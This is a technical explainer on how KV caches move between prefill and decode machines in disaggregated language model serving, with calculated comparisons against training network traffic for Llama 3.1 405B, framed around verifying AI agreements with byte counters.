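# KV-cache transfer in disaggregated language model serving, and how its network traffic compares with training traffic

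## Why language model serving now moves gigabytes between machines

Prefill–decode disaggregation runs a large language model on two groups of machines, one for processing prompts and one for writing answers. The first group produces a store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the second group needs before it can start. The cache therefore has to cross the data center's internal network, and for a long prompt it runs to gigabytes. Engineers care about the transfer because a slow one delays the answer. It also matters to people who design checks on AI agreements, because heavy traffic between accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI models, has long looked like a sign of training (creating a model) rather than serving (using a finished model to answer users).

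### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The model is a stack of layers, and in every layer a mechanism called attention lets the computation for one token draw on the tokens before it. For each token, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer computes a query for it, compares the query with every earlier key, and mixes the earlier values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

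The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. By the arithmetic in *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a prompt of 100,000 tokens leaves a cache of about 50 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model with 126 layers.

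### Why prefill and decode get in each other's way

Serving a request has two phases. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. Decode then generates the remaining tokens one by one, reading the cache at each step and adding to it.

The two phases strain different parts of the chip. An accelerator is limited both by how fast its arithmetic units can compute and by how fast it can fetch data from memory. Zhang's March 2026 slides, *Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference*, put NVIDIA's H800 at about 1,000 trillion operations and 3.3 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 300 operations per byte fetched. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, commonly take two bytes each, and applying one weight to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Processing a single token therefore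 takes only one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units sit mostly idle. About 300 tokens would have to share each fetch before arithmetic became the bottleneck. This rough calculation ignores the work of attention, but it agrees with a measurement on an older chip, NVIDIA's A100. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one prompt of 512 tokens was enough to occupy the A100 fully with a model of 13 billion parameters.

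Arithmetic speed limits prefill, except for short prompts, and memory bandwidth limits decode. Operators reduce the decode bottleneck by batching, which means generating the next token for many users at once so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Two things limit batching: each request has its own KV cache, which the chip must also read at every step, and all the caches must fit in memory together.

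Before 2024, most serving systems ran prefill and decode on the same accelerators, in mixed batches. Users notice two delays, the wait for the first token and the gap between later tokens. A prefill step usually takes much longer than a decode step, so a long new prompt delays the next token of every answer in progress on the same chip. Decoding also delays the new prompt's first token, because it uses part of the chip's capacity.

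Zhong and colleagues measured the interference with the 13-billion-parameter model, using prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 64, and requiring that 90% of requests stay within set delays. One A100 running both phases served about 1.6 requests per second. An A100 running only prefill served 5.6, and one running only decode served 10. Two A100s for prefill and one for decode could therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 each, about twice the rate of an A100 that runs both phases. This ideal figure leaves out the overhead of moving the cache, which they argue is small in a modern cluster if the operator places the two phases carefully.

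Chunked prefill is an alternative that needs no cache transfer. It cuts a long prompt into pieces and adds each piece to a batch of decoding requests, so that no single step takes very long. Zhong and colleagues object that this reduces the interference without removing it, and that it wastes memory bandwidth. Each piece needs the cache of all the pieces before it, so the total amount of cache to be read grows with the square of the number of pieces. Hao AI Lab (2025), which developed DistServe and so has an interest in the comparison, reports that even with chunking a single large prefill can stretch the gap between tokens by a factor of 2 to 30. The Chinese company Moonshot AI weighed the same choice for its serving platform and also kept the phases apart. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the need for a separate prefill pool was still under debate, but gives two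 reasons for the decision. Very long prompts call for spreading one prefill over several machines, an arrangement that decode does not share, and a separate pool offered a way to save accelerator memory.

### From two papers to common practice

*Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving each phase its own machines in a November 2023 preprint, and DistServe followed in January 2024. Moonshot AI was running the design at scale soon after. According to Zhang's timeline, Mooncake served a surge of users of the company's chatbot, Kimi, in March 2024. Qin and colleagues credit the design with letting Kimi handle 75% more requests. The design suited Kimi because its users sent long documents. In a sample of 23,608 requests from one hour, the average prompt had 8,590 tokens and the average answer 182, so prompts made up about 98% of the tokens.

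Elsewhere, adoption was slow at first. Hao AI Lab recalls considerable resistance from open-source developers in 2024, mainly because disaggregation requires rebuilding much of a serving system. By its account, adoption then rose quickly in 2025, as businesses began to care about steady response times and models spread over hundreds of accelerators. By 2026 the two leading open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, both supported disaggregation. So did NVIDIA's Dynamo and llm-d, which coordinate many such engines across a data center. Lin and colleagues describe the split as a central principle of both. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.0.0* (2026) release notes date the first production version to 12 March 2026.

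It is harder to establish how many services run this way. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls disaggregation the standard architecture for large-scale serving. *Beyond the Buzz*, by Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2026), says that large-scale deployment remains limited because the configurations are so hard to optimize. Four of these researchers also contributed to NVIDIA's announcement of Dynamo 1.0, so they are not hostile outsiders. Their judgement may be out of date, though, because it already appeared in the paper's June 2025 preprint.

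The evidence for disaggregation is stronger for some named companies than for others. Kimi is a clear case. According to PyTorch, Meta's engineers built a disaggregated version of vLLM that beat the company's existing system on both kinds of delay. The evidence on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is less direct. Hao AI Lab calls the company a very early adopter, but the best-documented configuration, with 3 eight-GPU servers for prefill and 9 for decode, appears to be a test that SGLang's developers ran with DeepSeek's model. NVIDIA (2026) names ByteDance, Pinterest and Tencent Cloud among the companies that use Dynamo in production, but a company can use Dynamo without separating prefill from decode. Overall, the evidence supports calling disaggregation ordinary at large services, though not universal, and is not enough to estimate what percentage of them use it.

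The newest deployments run prefill and decode on different kinds of chips. On 17 November 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) announced a production service that uses AMD GPUs for prefill and Cerebras chips, which hold model data in very fast on-chip memory, for decode. In Cerebras's own tests, this combination gave five times the throughput per megawatt of Cerebras chips alone. Two weeks later, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a similar pairing that uses NVIDIA racks for prefill, and said that deployments in customers' data centers had begun.

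*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents now dominate production inference traffic. Agents work through many turns and carry a long context from one to the next, and longer contexts require larger KV caches.

### The networks a cache may cross

Network engineers call traffic between machines inside a data center east–west, and traffic between the data center and the outside world north–south. A cache transfer is east–west traffic. A user's prompt and the answer to it are north–south traffic, and are usually only a few kilobytes of text.

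East–west traffic between accelerators runs on two kinds of network. The scale-up network connects accelerators within one server, typically eight, or within one rack, over very fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The slower scale-out network connects servers or racks. In the cluster where Zhang's group tested its transfer software, each server had eight H800 accelerators and eight network cards. Each card ran at 200 gigabits per second, for a total of 200 gigabytes per second per server. Scale-out networks for AI rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor in each transfer.

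Disaggregation does not always load the scale-out network. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* (2026), a post by AMD and the company Embedded LLM, describes splitting prefill and decode within a single eight-GPU server, so the cache need not leave the machine. This setup served 2.5 times as many requests within the latency limits as the same GPUs did with the phases mixed. Dynamo can also place prefill and decode in the same NVL72, a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. Measuring only the traffic between racks would miss these transfers.

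When the phases run on different servers that don't share a scale-up network, each request's KV cache has to cross the scale-out network. In the clusters that *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes, one RDMA network carries both these transfers and collective communication, in which accelerators working on one model exchange and combine their results. Collective communication is also the main kind of training traffic, so serving and training use the same network cards and cables.

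### What training sends

Training adjusts a model's weights over many steps. In each step, the accelerators run a new batch of text forward through the layers, much as in prefill, and compare the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. They then work backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and amount that the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, they update the weights.

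No single accelerator can do this for a large model, and engineers divide the work in several ways, usually at the same time:

- Data parallelism gives each of several copies of the model a different share of the batch. The copies must combine their gradients in every step so that their weights stay identical. This exchange is gradient synchronization.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer over several accelerators, which then have to exchange partial results within every layer. Because the exchanges are so frequent, operators prefer to keep them on the scale-up network.
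- Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different machines. Each machine passes its intermediate results, the pipeline activations, to the next one, and in the backward half of the step gradients of equal size come back.

Gradient synchronization relies on three collective operations. If four accelerators each hold their own version of the same list of gradients, a reduce-scatter adds the four lists together and leaves each accelerator with a different quarter of the summed list. An all-gather starts with one quarter of a list on each accelerator and ends with the whole list on all four. An all-reduce leaves the complete summed list on all four, and software commonly carries it out as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. Many training systems also save memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each accelerator. They need an all-gather to assemble a layer's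 weights before using them, and a reduce-scatter to distribute the gradients afterwards.

Tensor and pipeline parallelism are used in serving as well as training. Zhong and colleagues use both for serving because a large model may not fit on one accelerator and because splitting the work shortens the wait. Unlike training, serving has no backward pass, no gradients and nothing to synchronize between copies of the model.

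### Why anyone would need to tell them apart

Governments may one day agree to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states would accept such limits only if each could check that the others comply. An agreement might, for example, permit the serving of existing models but restrict large training runs, even though both use the same accelerators in the same buildings. One check the paper examines is the network tap, a device that would intercept data passing between chips so that the parties could compare it with the declared use. A state or company that wants to protect its models and its users' text might agree only to counters that log how many bytes enter and leave each machine, or each pod (a group of accelerators that the scheme treats as one unit). An inspector with only those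 logs would have to judge by the volume of traffic, the timing and regularity of its bursts, and its direction, meaning whether a machine mostly sends, mostly receives, or does both equally.

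## How a cache transfer travels from prefill to decode

### One request, step by step

A prefill instance and a decode instance are running copies of the same model, each on one or more accelerators. By default in vLLM, the decode instance fetches the KV cache from the prefill instance's memory. The steps below come mainly from vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* and from *Networking for Distributed Inference in llm-d*, by Kannan, Schour and colleagues.

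1. The user's prompt reaches a router, a program that stands in front of the instances. In the llm-d design that Cardace presents in *Distributed Inference with llm-d and Kubernetes*, the router first decides whether to split the request at all. If so, it picks both instances at the start.
2. The router sends the prompt to the prefill instance and asks for a single token. The prefill instance processes the prompt and leaves the KV cache in accelerator memory, in blocks that need not lie next to each other.
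3. The prefill instance replies with the block numbers and its own network address. The router passes these to the decode instance along with the prompt.
4. If the two instances have never exchanged a cache before, they tell each other over the ordinary network where their cache memory lies and how they have laid it out. They keep the connection for later requests.
5. The decode instance reserves space and issues an RDMA read. Its network card requests the blocks from the card in the prefill machine, which takes them straight from accelerator memory. The decode instance keeps generating tokens for other users in the meantime.
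6. Once the last block has arrived, the decode instance sends a completion notice and the prefill instance frees the memory. By default the prefill instance holds the blocks for 30 seconds, and short messages from a busy decode instance extend the deadline.
7. The decode instance starts generating. In AWS's *Disaggregated Inference* design, it produces even the first token of the answer, and the system discards the one that prefill produced.

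The choice of decode instance affects how much data has to move. With prefix caching, which keeps the KV cache of text already processed, the decode instance fetches only the blocks it lacks. But a router that chooses by load may pick an instance that has none of the conversation cached. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) reports that deployed systems choose by load. It also cites a trace of 4,300 coding-agent sessions with a median context of 66,700 tokens and a median new input of 1,100. With a context and input of those sizes, prefill computes about a thousand tokens, but the cache of the whole conversation may cross the network.

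vLLM has an optional mode for long conversations that adds a transfer in the other direction. Before it processes a new turn, the prefill instance reads the cache of earlier turns back from the decode instance that wrote the last answer.

### Pushing, pulling and sending layer by layer

Either side can start the transfer. In a pull, the decode instance reads the cache from the prefill instance, as in the steps above. In a push, the prefill instance writes the cache into memory that the decode instance has set aside.

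Operators can also choose when the data moves. A layer's keys and values are final as soon as that layer has processed the prompt, so the prefill instance can send them while it computes the next layer. Mooncake works this way, according to Yoon and Yu, whereas vLLM's default connector waits until prefill has finished. A pull after prefill adds its whole duration to the wait for the first token. Sending layer by layer hides the transfer behind the computation if the transfer is faster, but sometimes it is slower. For one application in Alibaba's production records, Yoon and Yu calculate that in the median hour of one week the average transfer took 1.10 times as long as prefill.

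AMD's MORI-IO connector for vLLM supports both methods, so the two could be compared on the same eight GPUs. In write mode, the router contacts both instances at once, and the prefill instance writes each layer's cache into the decode instance's memory as it finishes that layer. In read mode, the router contacts the decode instance only after prefill ends. According to vLLM, at eight requests per second, 73 of 100 requests met both delay limits in write mode and 70 did in read mode. With only 100 requests, a difference of three is weak evidence that pushing the cache is better.

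A prefill instance that pushes its cache does not always send it layer by layer. In vLLM's *NIXL push-mode KV transfer*, a newer alternative to the default connector, the decode instance sends the prefill instance a list of the blocks it has reserved. The prefill instance writes to those blocks only after prefill is complete. AMD's write mode also holds the data back until the last chunk of the prompt if the operator uses chunked prefill. An inspector who knows only that a service pushes its caches therefore cannot tell whether to expect one burst after prefill or smaller bursts throughout it.

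### The software that moves the data

The default connector uses NIXL, the NVIDIA Inference Xfer Library. NIXL gives serving software one set of commands for moving data between the memories of different machines, and interchangeable backends send the data. The default backend is UCX, a communication library widely used in scientific computing. Another backend is the Mooncake transfer engine, which Moonshot AI built for its own platform and which SGLang can also use. According to vLLM, the engine registers the accelerators' cache memory with the network so that transfers can read and write it directly without occupying the accelerators' computing units.

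Kannan and colleagues compared UCX, the Mooncake engine and UCCL, a newer backend they contributed themselves, by moving 1 to 8 gigabytes between two machines. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, all three reached 12.0 to 12.2 gigabytes per second out of a possible 12.5. At 400 gigabits per second, UCX and UCCL reached 49.5 gigabytes per second out of a possible 50, while Mooncake reached 38 to 42. On an otherwise idle network, a large cache transfer can therefore use most or nearly all of a link's capacity with any of these backends.

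### When the two sides split the model differently

Prefill and decode often split the model across different numbers of accelerators. With tensor parallelism, each accelerator usually holds only part of every layer's keys and values. Each decode process in vLLM therefore identifies which prefill processes hold the part it needs and reads only that part. The push connector also supports pipeline parallelism on the prefill side. In that case, each prefill machine writes the cache for its own layers into the matching place on the decode side, so a single request's cache arrives from several senders.

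DeepSeek-R1 uses a compressed form of attention in which every accelerator in a tensor-parallel group holds the same complete copy of the KV cache. If all the decode processes read from the same accelerator, its network link would become a bottleneck. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, avoid this with a fixed rule that determines which accelerator each decode process reads from. CloudMatrix384 is a system of 384 Huawei accelerators in 16 racks.

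Suppose that tensor parallelism splits the prefill instance over *P* processes, and that the decode instance consists of *G* parallel groups of *D* processes each. Counting from zero, process *t* of decode group *g* reads from this prefill process:

⌊*g* ÷ (*G* × *D* ÷ *P*)⌋ × *D* + *t*

The half-brackets mean rounding down. With 8 prefill processes and 8 decode groups of 2 processes each, the expression in parentheses equals 2 for group 5, and 5 ÷ 2 rounds down to 2, so the group's two processes read from prefill processes 4 and 5. Each of the 8 prefill processes supplies 2 of the 16 decode processes. This rule makes the traffic partly regular, because a given decode process always reads from the same position within a prefill instance, although the instance can change with every request.

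### Changing partners and fixed collectives

Training programs usually communicate through a library of collective operations, such as NVIDIA's NCCL. Momento's *Disaggregated LLM inference part 3*, a vendor's blog post, describes NCCL as built for collectives among a set of machines known at startup. A cache transfer instead runs between two instances that the router has picked for one request. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts training's synchronized collectives, which occur at predictable intervals, with inference's bursts between pairs of machines. The document was a draft for the internet's standards body and expired in August 2026.

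A record of which machines exchanged data could help distinguish training from disaggregated serving. Training repeats the same exchanges among the same machines at every step, while in a large service a decode machine receives caches from a changing set of prefill machines. This difference disappears in a small deployment with one prefill and one decode instance, because every transfer is between the same two instances.

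Knowing which library sent the data is less helpful for telling cache transfers from training traffic. NVIDIA lists other uses for NIXL, including delivering updated weights during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. UCCL uses NCCL's send and receive functions when it has to move a cache without RDMA. Serving also uses collectives. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which pass each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. In expert parallelism, these sub-networks sit on different accelerators, which have to exchange data in every mixture-of-experts layer.

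### Where a counter would register the transfer

A byte counter registers a cache transfer only if it is on the data's path. The answers in this table are based on how the hardware is connected, not on tests with counters.

| Path of the KV cache | Counter on the server's network card | Counter on a network switch |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-out network | Yes | Yes, on each switch along the route |
| CloudMatrix384's RDMA plane | Yes, on the accelerators' RDMA interfaces | Yes, on that plane's switches only |
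| Direct links inside a server or rack | No | No |
| Shared CXL memory | No | No |
| Optical circuits | Yes | No, an optical switch does not read the data |
| Ethernet between data centers | Yes, on the card that sends it | Yes, including switches at the edge of each site |

Calabria and colleagues propose measuring cache transfers on the scale-out network with RDMA counters and link utilization. Which switches a transfer crosses depends on where the prefill and decode instances are. Large networks have at least two tiers, with servers connected to leaf switches and leaf switches connected to spine switches. A transfer between two servers on the same leaf never reaches a spine. Operators can reduce latency by keeping transfers local. *Topology as an End-to-End Contract* reports that Hua, Lee and colleagues at Google reduced the average wait for the first token from 1.157 to 0.33 seconds by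 having the router pair instances that were close together on the network.

A counter that covers only RDMA traffic can miss a transfer when RDMA fails, because the software may silently switch to TCP, the ordinary internet protocol. A working service is unlikely to run on TCP for long. When Hua and colleagues forced the switch under load, 436 of 5,400 requests timed out. The serving software also keeps its own logs, and vLLM, for example, records the number of transfers, their average size and how long they took. An inspector could compare these logs with the hardware counters, though the operator controls the software that writes them.

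CloudMatrix384 has three separate networks. The fastest, the Unified Bus, connects all the accelerators and carries the exchanges between experts during decode. The RDMA plane carries the cache transfers, and the third network connects to the rest of the data center. Zuo and colleagues keep the transfers off the Unified Bus to avoid slowing decode. A counter on the RDMA plane would therefore record the transfers separately from the exchanges between experts. Its readings could not rule out training, though, because the same plane supports distributed training. The counter would also miss some cache traffic, because prefill fetches reusable blocks from earlier requests over the Unified Bus.

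Inside a server, the path depends on software as well as hardware. Many operators use Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in isolated containers and gives each container its own accelerators. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* states that prefill and decode in separate containers cannot use NVLink, and recommends RDMA even within one server. llm-d's *Remote Direct Memory Access (RDMA) and Networking Configuration* is less absolute. It says that direct copying requires both programs to have access to the accelerators involved, which a standard Kubernetes setup does not provide. A transfer within one server may therefore pass through network cards, but a switch would register it only if the data left the server.

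The same uncertainty applies to a whole rack. On NVIDIA's GB-series systems, vLLM's connector can send caches between servers over NVLink, but only if the operator turns on two settings. Otherwise it uses RDMA or TCP. The network cards can therefore record gigabytes of traffic or almost none for the same hardware and requests, depending on these settings.

CXL, a standard that lets several servers read and write a common pool of memory, removes the network from the transfer. The prefill accelerator can put the cache in the pool, and the decode accelerator can read it from there. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system that connects 16 servers this way. It reportedly cut the wait for the first token by 89.6% compared with Mooncake over RDMA. Electrical CXL links reach only a few meters.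 Ding and colleagues, who work for the chip company Marvell, propose an optical version with 32 terabytes of shared memory, which they have tested in emulation and simulation. A counter would have to be on the CXL links or in the memory device to record these transfers.

An optical circuit switch steers light from one fiber to another. The network cards still send and receive the data, so their counters work as usual. Yoon and Yu propose giving each cache transfer its own circuit. A mechanical optical switch can take up to 50 milliseconds to set one up, so their scheduler reserves the circuit while prefill is still running. An inspector could use the scheduler's calendar of reservations to see which instances had a connection and when. So far the design exists only in simulation.

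*Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes sending caches between data centers over Ethernet. Such a transfer would count as north–south traffic at the edge of each site, although it connects two parts of the same service. An operator who reads only the counters on a server's RDMA cards could miss the transfer if the data left through an ordinary network card.

### How collisions change what a switch records

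Even when a transfer crosses the scale-out network, the traffic measured on any one spine switch depends partly on chance. Two leaf switches usually have several equally short routes between them, one through each spine. The common routing method, equal-cost multi-path (ECMP), picks the spine using a number calculated from the sender's and receiver's addresses, their port numbers and the protocol. These are the same for every packet in a transfer, so all the packets take the same route. ECMP ignores the size of the transfer, so two large transfers can land on the same spine and share its capacity even if the others are idle. With four spines and an even spread, the chance of this is one in four.

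Lin and colleagues simulated cache transfers packet by packet. Their network had eight GPUs for prefill in one server and eight for decode in another, connected by two leaf switches and four spines. Every link ran at 100 gigabits per second, so the GPUs could together send twice as much as the spines could carry. The simulated model, Llama 3 8B, produced caches averaging 1.6 gigabytes. At 25 requests per second, as many as 18 transfers at a time went through two of the spines, while the other two carried little traffic.

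The proposed remedy, ARK, works because the sender can choose its own port number. Every server keeps a table of the spines in use. Before a transfer, the sender looks for a free spine, picks a port number that leads to it and announces the reservation to the other servers. If no spine is free, it picks one at random. With ARK, the peak fell below about eight transfers per spine. The mean completion time fell by 27.3%, and the time within which 95% of transfers finish (the 95th percentile) fell by 34.0%.

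Those are the best results from a range of request rates. At one request per second, transfers rarely overlapped and ARK saved only 1.9% of the mean completion time. At 30 per second it saved 13.8%. At that rate, the average demand was about 384 of the 400 gigabits per second that the spines could carry, which left little spare capacity to redistribute.

Simulations by Yoon and Yu also suggest that ECMP causes the delays. They tried adaptive routing, which steers traffic away from busy links, on a network whose upper tier had only about a third of full capacity. The share of agent requests served on time was within half a percentage point of the share on their optical network.

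For the same requests, a single spine switch can therefore record several seconds of saturation, almost no traffic, or an even load if the operator uses ARK. UCCL can split traffic over as many as 256 paths, according to llm-d, so that each spine carries only a fraction of a transfer. Training traffic faces the same routing problem. Lin and colleagues note that Meta and Alibaba kept ECMP in networks they built for training and worked around its weaknesses. To measure how much data a server sent, an inspector would need a counter on the server's network cards or on the leaf ports they connect to. Even there, a collision would make the same transfer look slower and longer.

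## Volume: cache transfers against gradients and pipeline activations

A byte counter on a network card shows how much data a server sent. To interpret that number, an inspector needs to know how much each kind of work would send. Three quantities matter here, and they can rank the same workloads differently:

- Bytes per event is the size of one transfer. An event can be the cache of one request, the gradients of one training step, or the activations of one batch as they pass from one machine to the next.
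- Bytes per token divides the traffic by the amount of text the machines processed.
- Average rate per accelerator divides the traffic by the elapsed time and the number of accelerators. A counter read over minutes or hours gives this figure.

The rates below are averages in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), so they don't show bursts. Eight gigabits make one gigabyte. Training can send data at close to the link's full speed and then almost nothing while the accelerators compute, so its average rate is well below its peak (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*).

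The main example is Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the model's dimensions and its training setup in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The traffic figures for this model are calculated from those numbers, not measured on a network.

### The cache of one token

Lin and colleagues give the standard formula for the size of a KV cache:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

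The 2 stands for one key and one value. Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, and each run is called a head. In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads, but groups of 16 share one set of keys and values, so it has only 8 KV heads. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes in BF16, a common 16-bit format. With 126 layers, the cache takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token.

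A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore produces a cache of about 52 gigabytes (48 GiB). If eight GPUs share the prefill, each sends about 6.5 gigabytes. For a prompt of 8,590 tokens, the average in Kimi's traffic, each would send about 0.55 gigabytes.

### What one token and one step cost in training

In pipeline parallelism, the sender at each boundary between two groups of layers passes on, for every token, one number for each unit of the model's hidden width, the length of the list that represents a token between layers:

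activation bytes per token = hidden width × bytes per value

Llama 3.1 405B has a hidden width of 16,384, so each token sends 32,768 bytes of activations across each pipeline boundary, and a gradient of the same size returns in the backward pass. One token's KV cache is 15.75 times the size of either transfer. This ratio equals 2 × layers × KV heads ÷ attention heads, so it depends only on the model's shape.

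Meta split the model into 16 pipeline stages, with 15 boundaries between them. If each stage is one continuous run of layers, the forward pass sends 491,520 bytes per token across these boundaries, almost the same as the size of the token's cache. Sending a prompt's cache to a decode machine therefore creates about half as much traffic per token as the forward and backward passes through this training pipeline combined.

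Gradients do not depend on the number of tokens in the same way. There is one gradient value for each weight, and the copies of the model combine them once per step however much text they have processed. A common method is the ring all-reduce, in which each of *N* workers cuts its list of gradients into *N* chunks and passes one chunk at a time to its neighbor. The reduce-scatter takes *N* − 1 passes and the all-gather another *N* − 1. Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce*, state the resulting volume:

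bytes sent per worker = 2 × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* × gradient bytes

In a ring all-reduce with many workers, each worker sends about twice the size of its gradients and receives the same amount. Adding more workers hardly changes these volumes.

Gradient traffic depends on how the GPUs exchange gradients as well as on the gradients' size. In one of Avesani and colleagues' examples, eight GPUs each hold a small model of 128 million weights, with 256 megabytes of gradients. In a ring exchange, each GPU sends 448 megabytes. If each GPU instead sent all its gradients to the other seven, it would send about 1.8 gigabytes. A tree-shaped exchange moves the same total as the ring but divides it unevenly, depending on each GPU's place in the tree.

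For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta combined 8-way tensor parallelism with the 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupies 128 GPUs. Each GPU holds about 3.2 billion weights, whose gradients take up 6.3 gigabytes in BF16. A run on 16,384 GPUs has 128 copies of the model, and in a ring all-reduce of the gradients across those copies, each GPU sends 12.6 gigabytes per step. That is about twice what each of eight prefill GPUs sends for a 100,000-token prompt.

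Together, the GPUs in the run send about 206 terabytes of gradient traffic per step. A step covers 16.8 million tokens, so this comes to about 12.3 megabytes per token, or 24 times the size of a token's cache.

### From bytes to average rates

Turning these amounts into rates requires the speed of the computation. For the 16,384-GPU run, Meta reports 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At that speed a step lasts about 6.2 seconds, and the rates follow:

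- Each GPU sends 12.6 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, an average of about 16 Gbit/s.
- Each copy of the model processes 131,072 tokens per step, so 4.3 gigabytes of activations cross each pipeline boundary in each direction. If the eight GPUs of a stage share the work, each sends about 0.7 Gbit/s forward across its boundary and receives 0.7 Gbit/s of gradients back. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline has two boundaries and sends about 1.4 Gbit/s in all.
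- A prefill GPU running at the same speed needs only the forward pass, two operations per weight and token. It processes about 490 tokens per second and produces about 2 Gbit/s of cache.

Gradient synchronization therefore sends about eight times as much data per GPU per second as cache transfer. This ratio is a third of the per-token ratio because prefill has no backward pass and so processes three times as many tokens per second as training does.

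Meta's GPUs had 400 Gbit/s links, so on average the gradients use about 4% of the link capacity and the cache transfers would use about 0.5%.

The cache figure applies to a prefill GPU that is always busy and sends each token's cache exactly once. In a real service, quiet hours lower the average. If there are more or fewer decode GPUs than prefill GPUs, each decode GPU also receives data at a different rate than each prefill GPU sends it. In the SGLang test with three prefill servers and nine decode servers, each decode GPU would receive on average a third of what each prefill GPU sends.

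Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic than any of these, but operators usually keep that traffic inside a server. Avesani and colleagues count two all-reduces of the activations per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At the speed above, this is about 300 Gbit/s per GPU in the training run. Prefill performs half as many all-reduces per token but handles three times as many tokens per second, so with the same 8-way split it would produce about 460 Gbit/s. A counter on the links inside a server could therefore show more traffic for prefill than for training.

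### When the order changes

Two short formulas show which assumptions matter. In both, *F* is the number of operations per second on each GPU.

gradient rate ≈ bytes per gradient × *F* ÷ (3 × tokens per model copy per step)

cache rate ≈ cache bytes per token × *F* ÷ (2 × number of weights)

The model's size cancels out of the gradient formula because a larger model has more gradients to exchange but also takes longer per step. The gradient rate depends on how much text each copy processes before it synchronizes. Meta began the training run with 4 million tokens per step and ended with 16 million. With the same GPUs running at the same speed, that change alone would cut the gradient rate to a quarter.

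The two formulas are equal at about 1.05 million tokens per copy per step. If each copy processes more tokens than that between synchronizations, training Llama 3.1 405B sends gradients more slowly than a busy prefill GPU sends cache. A run on 2,048 GPUs with the same batch of 16.8 million tokens would be almost exactly at this point, because it would have only 16 copies of the model.

Meta's actual run probably sent more data than the simple estimate. It exchanged gradients in a 32-bit format, and each GPU stored only a slice of the weights, so it had to fetch the rest from other GPUs before using them. If each exchange happens once per step, the average traffic is about 24 Gbit/s.

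The activation estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that the eight GPUs of a stage split the activations among themselves before sending them and that the receiving GPUs reassemble them, a technique from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Without it, all eight would send the same data and the rate would be eight times higher. Meta also used an interleaved pipeline, in which each stage holds several separate pieces of the model instead of one run of consecutive layers, so every token passes through each stage several times. Meta's paper does not give the number of pieces for this model, but at the extreme of one layer per piece, the rate would again be about eight times higher.

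Long prompts lower the rate of cache transfer, because attention compute grows with the square of the prompt's length while the cache grows only linearly. Storing each cached value in one byte instead of two halves the traffic.

| Traffic of Llama 3.1 405B, calculated | Average sent per GPU, Gbit/s |
|---|---|
| Gradients, 16,384 GPUs | 16 |
| Gradients in 32 bits plus gathering of weights, 16,384 GPUs | 24 |
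| Gradients, 8,192 GPUs in Meta's published configuration | 8.6 |
| Gradients, 2,048 GPUs with the same batch | 1.9 |
| Activations, one boundary, each direction | 0.7 |
| Activations without the division among eight GPUs | 5.5 |
| Cache transfer, prompts short enough to ignore attention | 2.0 |
| Cache transfer, prompts of 100,000 tokens | 1.4 |
| Cache transfer, one byte per value | 1.0 |

Training can also send keys and values, the same vectors that a prefill machine sends to a decode machine. For the last part of pre-training, Meta used sequences of 131,072 tokens and divided each one among 16 groups of GPUs. In every layer, the groups collected one another's keys and values with an all-gather. By the formulas above, each GPU would send about 8 gigabytes of keys and values per step in the forward pass alone, nearly two-thirds as much as the gradients.

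### How the attention design changes the cache

Llama 3.1 405B uses grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache by having query heads share KV heads. Without it, each of the 128 query heads would need its own keys and values, and the cache would be 16 times as large, at 8.3 megabytes per token. A busy prefill GPU would then send about 33 Gbit/s, twice the gradient rate of the 16,384-GPU run.

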